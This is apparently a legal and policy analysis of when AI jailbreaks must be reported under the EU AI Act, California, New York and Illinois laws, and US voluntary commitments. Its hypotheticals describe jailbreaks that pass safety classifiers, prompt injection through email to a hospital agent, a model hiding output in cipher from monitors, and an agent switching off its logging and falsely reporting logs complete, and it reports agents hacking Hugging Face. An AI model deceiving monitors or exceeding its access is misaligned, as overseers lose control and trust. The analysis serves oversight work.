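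The Commission published a reporting form for these models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows the Code's list of information. The law firm act legal says one would expect such a form to include a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm also notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle it compares to Europe's data breach rules. It doubts the principle will hold in practice, and a developer deciding whether to file a borderline report would probably share that doubt.

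### Deadlines for high-risk systems

Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems (providers) to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. This authority is the national body that checks product safety. If the provider doesn't know where the incident occurred, it reports to the authority in the country where the company that deployed the system is located.

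Bypassing a system's safeguards can also cause a reportable incident under the AI Act. For example, a recruitment system might have safeguards that stop it from sorting candidates by ethnicity. A recruiter might find a wording that gets around them, and her company might use it to reject hundreds of applicants. The European Commission lists a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity among its examples of reportable breaches of fundamental rights. If the recruiter's workaround was reasonably foreseeable, the provider has 15 days to report.

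A company that uses a high-risk system, such as the recruiter's employer, must also report any serious incident it identifies. It must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities, and the Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the company cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. In this example, only the people who exploited the bypass know about it at first, so the provider may not hear of it until a rejected applicant complains.

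The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for the date the provider detected the incident and the date it became aware that the incident was reportable. The distinction makes sense for a jailbreak, because an engineer might notice on Monday that a recruitment system has ignored a safeguard and learn only on Friday that the employer used the result to reject people. The provider detected the incident on Monday, but the reporting deadline more plausibly runs from Friday. A company could abuse this by taking a long time to decide what it had seen, but the form at least makes that delay visible.

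Article 73 also affects how quickly a provider can fix the vulnerability. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The Commission would apply this restriction to changes to the logs, and to software updates and configuration changes in the parts of the system that were involved. For most jailbreaks, the obvious repair is such an update. The provider can still make it quickly, but it has to notify the authorities first and should keep a copy of the system as it was before the update. The Code's commitment on serious incidents has no equivalent rule.

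Many providers will have to report much less than this under Article 73, because other EU laws already require reports from their industries. For medical devices, and for many systems used in finance or critical infrastructure, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The Commission has promised to explain how the AI Act fits with several other laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with the security of digital products.

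### What applies in December 2026

The duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models is already in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

The start date for high-risk systems is less clear. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission told companies to expect the reporting duty in August 2026. Lawmakers then passed the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because the technical standards and the national authorities were running late. The regulation postpones the main rules until December 2, 2027 for systems with a listed use, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated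 products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus postpones the sections of the Act that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Article 73 is elsewhere in the Act, and the postponement does not mention it. On a literal reading, the reporting duty therefore began on August 2, 2026. But it binds only providers of "high-risk AI systems", and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply yet.

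The more sensible reading is that nobody has to file an Article 73 report until the postponed rules begin. The Omnibus gives this reading some support. When lawmakers explained a separate change for machinery, they grouped Article 73 with the rules that start in August 2028 and wrote that they wanted to avoid a legal gap. They also exempted systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin from most of the Act's high-risk rules, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A provider whose system contributed to a death this winter would still be wise to report it, since a court might prefer the literal reading.

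The Omnibus also changes who will receive some of these reports. If one company makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, it will normally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A developer that sold a hiring tool built on its own model would therefore send reports about the model and the tool to the AI Office, under different articles.

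Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and order recalls. It acts through the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

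The Omnibus gives the AI Office more detailed powers over the AI systems it supervises. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. It can also make a company's promises legally binding, and fine a company that breaks them or supplies misleading information. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate. These powers apply to systems such as chatbots and hiring tools. The Office's powers over the underlying models come from the original Act.

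### A definition written for systems

That split between models and systems complicates the reporting duty. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product that people use, such as the homework tutor built on somebody else's model. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only as an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system", but Article 55 requires developers of *models* to report serious incidents. The European Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft guidance.

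The mismatch matters little for an ordinary jailbreak of a chatbot, because the chatbot is a system whose safeguards have malfunctioned, and the developer runs both the model and the product. It matters more when one company trains a model and another builds the product. If the tutor's maker removes half the safeguards and a student then gets dangerous instructions out of it, the system has arguably malfunctioned while the model has done what the maker set it up to do. It is also unclear what counts as a system when a developer uses an unreleased model inside its own offices.

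The Code (Samwald et al.) deals with this by requiring a signatory to report if its model's "involvement", direct or indirect, led to the harm, whether or not the model malfunctioned. The duty covers the model's entire life, including before release. This is a practical solution, and the Commission has adopted separate guidelines on how it applies the term to models. But the Code cannot change the Act, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code can still rely on the Act's narrower wording.

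The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also reported broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms were vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to design reporting procedures. The draft guidance answers some of this criticism with examples, but only for high-risk systems.

The definition was hard to apply in July 2026, when an AI agent belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Hennis, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), is more doubtful that OpenAI had to file a report it sent to the EU. The agent acted on its own, so the incident differs from a user's jailbreak. But if lawyers can disagree about whether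 a company had to report an actual break-in, a company that has only found a bypass can be fairly confident that the definition doesn't cover it.

### When a bypass has hurt nobody

The AI Office can still learn of a bypass that caused no harm through the Code's rules on model reports. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report describes the safeguards, their limitations, and the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold.

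The developer must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Samwald and colleagues give several examples that could fit a jailbreak:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed has come true;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

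A near miss involving a "similar model" also counts, so a developer may have to revise its own report after someone jailbreaks a competitor's model.

The developer must also reassess its safety framework, which describes how it manages risk across all its models, if its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. The AI Office receives the framework again only if the developer changes it, so a reassessment that leads to no changes stays inside the company.

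Suppose a developer that has signed the Code sells a chatbot in Europe. In its model report, the developer states that the risk of the chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon is acceptable because two classifiers block nearly all dangerous requests. It lists a universal jailbreak that gets past both classifiers as a condition that would undermine this justification.

On day 1, a researcher sends the developer such a jailbreak. Staff reproduce it on day 3. On day 6, they search their records and find that one customer had already used the technique to get detailed instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer closes the account and calls the police, who find that the customer never bought any materials.

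No one is ill, so there is no serious incident and the Code's deadlines for such incidents do not apply. But a condition in the model report has been met. The developer can also hardly deny that this was a near miss, because a customer had the instructions and only his failure to use them prevented a possible disaster. The developer must update the report, which requires a new risk assessment. If it concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must strengthen the safeguards and, where necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

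Say the assessment takes until day 30, when the developer's managers approve the new report. The developer must give the AI Office access to it within five business days, or by about day 37. The new version has to include a log of what changed and why, so the Office would learn about the jailbreak from that log. If the customer had used the pathogen and killed someone, the developer would have had to report within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

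The assessment is the slow part. The Code requires the developer to finish its update within "a reasonable amount of time", which it does not define. Some delay is fair, because an update is supposed to contain a proper analysis. But a government that wanted to warn laboratories about a suspicious customer would need to know on day 6, and this route does not require the developer to tell it then.

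Much depends on the developer's judgement. If the search on day 6 had found no misuse, the developer could argue that there was no near miss, though it would still have to update the report because a listed condition had been met. If the developer had blocked the technique by day 5, it might argue that its original explanation was sound again. That argument is weaker, because the explanation had failed for a time and the safeguards it described had changed.

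The developer would have its strongest case for not updating its report if the report had been less specific. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. Suppose the report had said that some jailbreaks would succeed and that the risk was acceptable anyway. The developer could then say it had already accounted for this jailbreak and conclude that nothing had materially undermined the report. This creates a poor incentive, because a developer that commits to a precise condition is more likely to owe an update than one that keeps its report vague.

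Regular updates don't entirely close this gap. Developers must send a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what its setup allows people to do with it) are unchanged. A jailbreak doesn't make a model more capable. One could argue that it changes the affordances, because the Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as a source of risk under that heading, but a developer that wanted to avoid an update could argue the opposite.

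For some harmless bypasses, a different company may have to report. Under NIS2, an EU law on cybersecurity, operators of essential services must report incidents that have caused or are capable of causing severe disruption, with an early warning due within 24 hours. If an attacker used a jailbroken model to get into a power company's network and the company caught him in time, it might have to report the near miss, though it may not know that a jailbreak was involved.

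The AI Office can also ask developers about incidents directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Signatories of the Code must keep records of their tests, safeguards and main decisions about risk so that they can answer such questions. Questioning could reveal a bypass that a developer had decided not to report, if someone at the Office suspected enough to ask about it.

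## California, New York and Illinois: critical safety incidents

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California wrote the definition, and the other two states copied it almost word for word. It is much narrower than the EU's definition of a serious incident. A jailbreak usually has to contribute to a catastrophe before the developer must report it. One part of the definition requires no harm, but it concerns models that deceive their developers, and few jailbreaks fit it.

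### Who must report in California

California's law, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the statute's text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any further training the developer does later.

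Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, have extra duties, such as publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers.

A business that only builds products on somebody else's model has no duty to report. If a student got dangerous instructions out of a homework tutor built this way, any report would have to come from the company that trained the underlying model. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

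### The four kinds of incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

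Lawmakers chose to leave out most harmless events. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last days in the legislature, lists changes lawmakers had made to satisfy opponents. One limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The weights category has little to do with jailbreaks, because typing prompts into a chatbot and reading its answers doesn't copy or change the weights. A jailbreak could be a step in a theft, for example if an attacker tricked a coding agent inside the developer's network into copying the weights. Even then, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft unless it led to an injury.

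Loss of control has a lower threshold for harm, since a single injury is enough, but the category may not cover jailbreaks. SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Elsewhere, it refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of models that escape from people. A model that follows a jailbreaker's instructions is still under a user's control. On that reading, if someone uses a jailbreak to get advice on poisoning a relative, who then falls ill, the incident is not reportable. One could argue, however, that the developer lost control of the model when its safeguards failed.

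An attack is harder to classify when the user is innocent. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email to a hospital that cause the hospital's AI agent to cancel patients' treatment. The attacker then controls the agent, and neither the developer nor the hospital does. If a patient is hurt, a cautious developer would report the incident.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The catastrophe category depends on a long definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

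- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement excludes some very costly jailbreaks. If someone posts a jailbreak online and a thousand unconnected criminals each use it to steal $2 million, the victims lose $2 billion in total. But the developer could argue that these were a thousand separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

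The statute also leaves unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". The natural reading is that the harm must reach the threshold, so a developer reports only after more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured. But the statute refers to "harm" from a catastrophic risk without repeating the threshold. If a terrorist used a jailbroken model to make a nerve agent and killed three people before the police stopped him, one could argue that the risk had begun to materialise and that the three deaths were the harm. That reading would make the law more useful and fit the legislature's stated aim of informing officials about "ongoing and emerging risks". I think a court would probably prefer the stricter reading, though, because a risk of mass death hasn't materialised when three people die.

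Jailbreaks used to get help with weapons fit this definition best, because the model only has to give expert-level help, even if a human directs every step. If a universal jailbreak got a model to explain how to grow and spread a pathogen, and the outbreak seriously injured 60 people, the developer would have to report the incident.

The words about human oversight apply to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the matching Illinois definition, also describes the cyberattack as "unsupervised". Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak to get a model to write a computer worm, then releases the worm himself and causes $2 billion of damage. The attack seems to fall outside the definition because a human supervised it throughout.

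Whether a jailbroken agent acts without meaningful supervision depends on how much of the work the attacker hands over. If he gives the agent a list of 500 companies and leaves it unattended to pick targets, break in and demand ransoms, it probably does. If he approves each break-in, he is probably supervising it. Many attacks will fall somewhere in between, and the developer may have to guess from the agent's logs alone how closely the attacker was watching.

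Two arguments support covering attacks that a human directs. First, the statute's opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the possible catastrophic risks and say that such risks can come from malicious use. But findings don't override a definition, and an unsupervised attack can be malicious too. Second, a jailbroken model is arguably "evading the control" of its developer, so the worm would be covered after all. But that reading would make the words about human oversight nearly pointless, since almost any cyberattack with a jailbroken model would count anyway. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

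The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. A developer can rely on this exclusion if a jailbroken model only repeats material from a chemistry textbook. It has a weaker case if the model combines forty papers into one working procedure and corrects the user's mistakes, because that help isn't publicly available in a similar form. The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't protect a developer whose agent carried out an attack.

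SB 53's exclusion requires the public source to be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use it by pointing to another company's chatbot. This would have mattered for the defence Anthropic used in June, when it showed that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. A developer could still argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to the harm if an attacker could easily have used a different one.

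### Whether a jailbreak can count as deception

The deception category is the only one that could make a harmless jailbreak reportable, but in an ordinary jailbreak the user deceives the model. For example, someone might pretend to be a nurse to find out how much of a drug is fatal. If the model answers, it has not deceived anyone.

Some jailbreaks involve the model in the deception. For example, a user might persuade a chatbot to write its answers in a cipher so that the developer's monitoring classifier won't recognise them. The statute doesn't require the model to have come up with the method. But it does require the model to use deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer", which sounds more like a model working against its developer than one following a user's formatting request.

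The argument is stronger if the model goes further than the user asked. For example, a user might jailbreak an agent to get help with a cyberattack, and the agent might then deceive the developer by switching off its own logging and saying that the logs are complete.

Even then, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The chatbot might meet this test if it used its cipher to hide instructions for making a nerve agent, but clearly not if it hid answers to long-division problems. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for that increase. A developer that expected some jailbreaks to succeed could therefore argue that the risk was no greater than it had already assumed, and a developer in the EU could defend a vague model report in much the same way. A regulator could reply that this assumption relied on a classifier that no longer worked.

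The evaluation exception means that deception is not reportable when it appears in a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception itself. If red-teamers are checking whether a model will lie to its developer and it does, the developer doesn't have to report the lie. If they are testing only its knowledge of chemistry and it unexpectedly hides its work from the monitors, the exception arguably doesn't apply. The exception is limited to deception, so it doesn't cover a reportable injury caused by a test.

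A jailbreak can therefore be reportable before anyone is hurt, but only if the model takes part in the deception and the potential harm is very severe.

### Deadlines and the contents of a report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

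The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, which limits its value as an early warning system. The customer in the earlier example, who used a jailbreak to get instructions for growing a pathogen, never bought any materials. If he had been buying them when the developer found out, the danger would have been urgent, but no catastrophe would have occurred yet. SB 53 would therefore not have required the developer to call the police unless the model had also deceived the developer, though most developers would presumably call anyway.

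The reporting mechanism asks for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

The statute doesn't require the developer to describe the bypass, analyse its cause or explain the fix. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. A brief report is quick to write and reveals little if stolen, but it also leaves Cal OES with little to pass on to other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

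California exempts the reports from public records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security, but CalMatters (2025) notes that the versions lawmakers see may be redacted.

The maximum penalty is $1 million. The Assembly committee says lawmakers cut it from $10 million. For a company with barely $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, so the risk of public embarrassment may matter more.

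### Other ways for California to hear of a jailbreak

Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they and developers can file confidentially. A researcher who found a dangerous jailbreak could use it, but she would have to explain why her finding qualified as a critical safety incident, which would usually be hard if nobody had been hurt. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The statute doesn't require it to reply to the researcher or alert the developer.

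SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but no one needs to have been harmed. An engineer could therefore lawfully warn the attorney general about a jailbreak that her employer has no duty to report. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so an outside red-teamer might not have it.

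The law also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might break this rule if it knew of a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons and kept advertising that nobody could bypass its safeguards, but it could avoid this by saying nothing about them.

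A large developer must also comply with its own published framework, so a promise there to notify the government of severe jailbreaks would be enforceable. SB 53 doesn't require such a promise, and it has no equivalent of the EU's updated model reports, through which the AI Office may learn of a bypass that caused no harm.

### New York's shorter clock

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

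That second starting point, reasonable belief, was a late concession to legislators. According to City & State (2025), Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Under the reasonable-belief standard, a developer can't delay its report by taking a long time to decide whether an incident happened.

Suppose that at noon on a Monday, police tell a developer that a toxin has left 60 people seriously ill and that the suspect had consulted its model. Staff immediately find the conversations and see that a jailbreak got the model to explain how to make the toxin, but they need ten more days to confirm that the explanation was expert-level help. In New York, the report is probably due by noon on Thursday, because the facts already support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered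 the incident only on day 10, which would give it until day 25. If more of the toxin is missing, both states also expect the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

In New York, developers will send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and fund that office through fees. The office can write rules, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use that power to require reports of severe jailbreaks without new legislation. A developer would probably object that the legislature has already decided what must be reported, and the office would have to show that its rule fits the law's purpose.

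The penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report, but the attorney general can't seek this penalty if they don't.

### Illinois's clock and audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's four kinds of incident and its definition of catastrophic risk. All the doubts about supervised cyberattacks and deceptive models therefore apply in Illinois too.

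Illinois also gives developers 72 hours, but it uses only the reasonable-belief standard. Developers must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | Reasonable belief that it occurred |
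| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

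The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company failed to report one. She may still find an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the audit must assess the company's internal controls. She would therefore have a good case for seeing records of how staff handled the past year's jailbreaks.

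### The first year of California's law

The number of critical safety incidents that developers have reported to California is not public. Cal OES gives no count on its page about the law, and the public can't request the reports. The first yearly summary will be anonymous and combine the incidents. If there are only one or two, the summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying the developer.

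The first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophe unless a model has deceived its developer, so a break-in that lasts days and hurts nobody can easily fall outside it.

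California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisances. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If that is right, poor monitoring would also have delayed any deadline that ran from discovery. The EU's code tries to prevent this by making developers look for incidents.

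OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It then disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). So far, the public has learned more about incidents from companies' announcements than from California's reporting system.

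Outsiders can check whether companies publish what they should, but not whether they file the incident reports they should, because all of those reports are secret. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

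The most detailed study of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper supports the law's basic approach, which is to let companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, and sees the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. But it also says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state still has to decide, among other things, how to sort that information as it comes in.

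After working on the study, five contributors moved to organisations with an interest in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, joined OpenAI. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, which receives the incident reports. The other two moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. These ties are a reason for some caution about the study's support for the law, but less about its call for more reporting, which would mean more work for the companies and Cal OES.

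In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The resulting recommendations include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they are not yet law. SB 53 requires a yearly review only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. To make dangerous jailbreaks reportable, the legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

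### If federal rules replace state reports

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override all three states' laws. If it did so without creating a federal reporting duty, these laws would no longer require developers to report even a catastrophic jailbreak to any state.

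Each state can let developers meet its reporting rule by following federal requirements instead. To do so, the state designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version satisfies the state's rule by following it, and violates state law if it doesn't. Federal guidance with no penalties of its own could therefore become enforceable through the states.

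The three states might not accept the same federal rule. A federal deadline of 15 days would match California's but would hardly be equivalent to 72 hours. New York would also require developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them. Illinois would accept a federal scheme only if it included independent audits of incident reporting, though the state's own audits don't directly cover incident reporting.

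## Federal arrangements and voluntary promises in the United States

No federal statute specifically requires AI companies to report jailbreaks. Congress is deadlocked over AI legislation, so the federal government relies on promises from the companies. Some of these promises cover more than the state laws do, because they can apply to a jailbreak that has hurt nobody, but they are also vaguer. A company that breaks one might face no penalty or have to take its best model off the market.

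### Anthropic's promise to notify the government

On June 30, 2026, the day the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic published a set of promises to the US government. It promised that when "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns are identified", it will quickly investigate, triage and notify the "appropriate government counterparts".

The word "or" makes this promise broader than any of the statutes. A significant jailbreak is enough even if nobody has misused it, so a red-teamer's demonstration could qualify. Anthropic also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently, whereas California's law doesn't require a developer to describe its fix.

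The promise is much less precise about timing and recipients. Anthropic doesn't define "quickly" in days, and it lists notification last, after investigation and triage. It also doesn't say which officials are appropriate. It had spent the previous ten weeks working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several national security agencies. The choice could matter a lot, since in June a warning that reached the White House and the Treasury ended in an order from Commerce.

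The largest gap in the promise is that Anthropic does not define "significant". A universal jailbreak would surely count. It is less clear whether narrow jailbreaks that unblock something harmful would, because Anthropic considers them typically of low to moderate severity. The company also wrote on June 30 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor, including the one Amazon found. Read literally, the promise might therefore not cover the bypass that led to it. Anthropic would presumably report a similar one anyway after losing two models for more than two weeks, but the wording of the promise does not require it to.

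Anthropic decides which cases are significant, and officials would not normally see the ones it leaves out. But they might hear of one from someone else, as they did from Amazon, and would want to know why Anthropic had not reported it. That gives the company a reason to report borderline cases.

### The conditions for lifting the export controls

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. According to the letter, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

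Cyber Security News (2026) describes the first commitment slightly differently, as one to detect and *report* security risks. If Anthropic must report security risks, it has to tell the government about at least some jailbreaks that nobody has exploited. If it only has to address the risks, it could fix such a jailbreak without telling anyone and still satisfy the letter, though perhaps not its own public promise.

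| | Anthropic's public promise | Conditions in Lutnick's letter |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic reports | Significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns | Any malicious activity and, in one account, security risks |
| A jailbreak that nobody has misused | Covered if significant | Covered only as a security risk |
| Deadline | "Quickly" | None in either account |
| Consequence of failing to report | None stated | Commerce may restore the export controls |

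The condition about malicious activity applies no matter how minor the activity is. Taken literally, it would cover every scammer who asks Fable 5 for help with a fraudulent email, even if the model refuses. Neither side can want that many reports, so they probably have some understanding about which cases to report. But if the understanding is informal, Anthropic can't be sure that the next officials will share it.

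### The executive order and the unpublished tests

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, ten days before the shutdown. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) lists its main parts: a cybersecurity clearinghouse, stronger defences for federal agencies, more hiring, and a framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The review can last up to a month, and Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. None of these parts requires anyone to report incidents.

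Government testers could still find a jailbreak during the review, before the model's release, but people usually keep finding new ones after a model goes on sale. The government helped red-team Fable 5 before its launch, and Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the launch.

The clearinghouse might receive information about some jailbreaks indirectly. Anthropic, which has promised to take part, describes it as a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. If an attacker used a jailbroken model to find an unknown vulnerability in hospital software, that vulnerability would be an obvious thing to send. It is less clear whether the jailbreak itself would belong there, since it is a weakness in the model's safeguards and not in the hospital's software. In the Amazon case there would have been little to send, because the researchers used known vulnerabilities and flaws they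 had planted themselves.

The order also led to a set of voluntary tests for advanced models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in early August that the White House had completed this framework on time. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They show how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, which helps in judging how much a jailbreak matters, but they do not show whether one exists.

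The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether a participating company has to report a safeguard failure or submit its model for another test after fixing one. The scope is also uncertain. Shortly before the White House finished the framework, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted open questions about the review process and about what counted as a frontier model.

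OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the other companies that reviewed the framework with the White House know more about it than their smaller competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well on them. But it is much harder to see why the government would need to hide which models the framework covers or what their developers have to report.

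### The White House Accord

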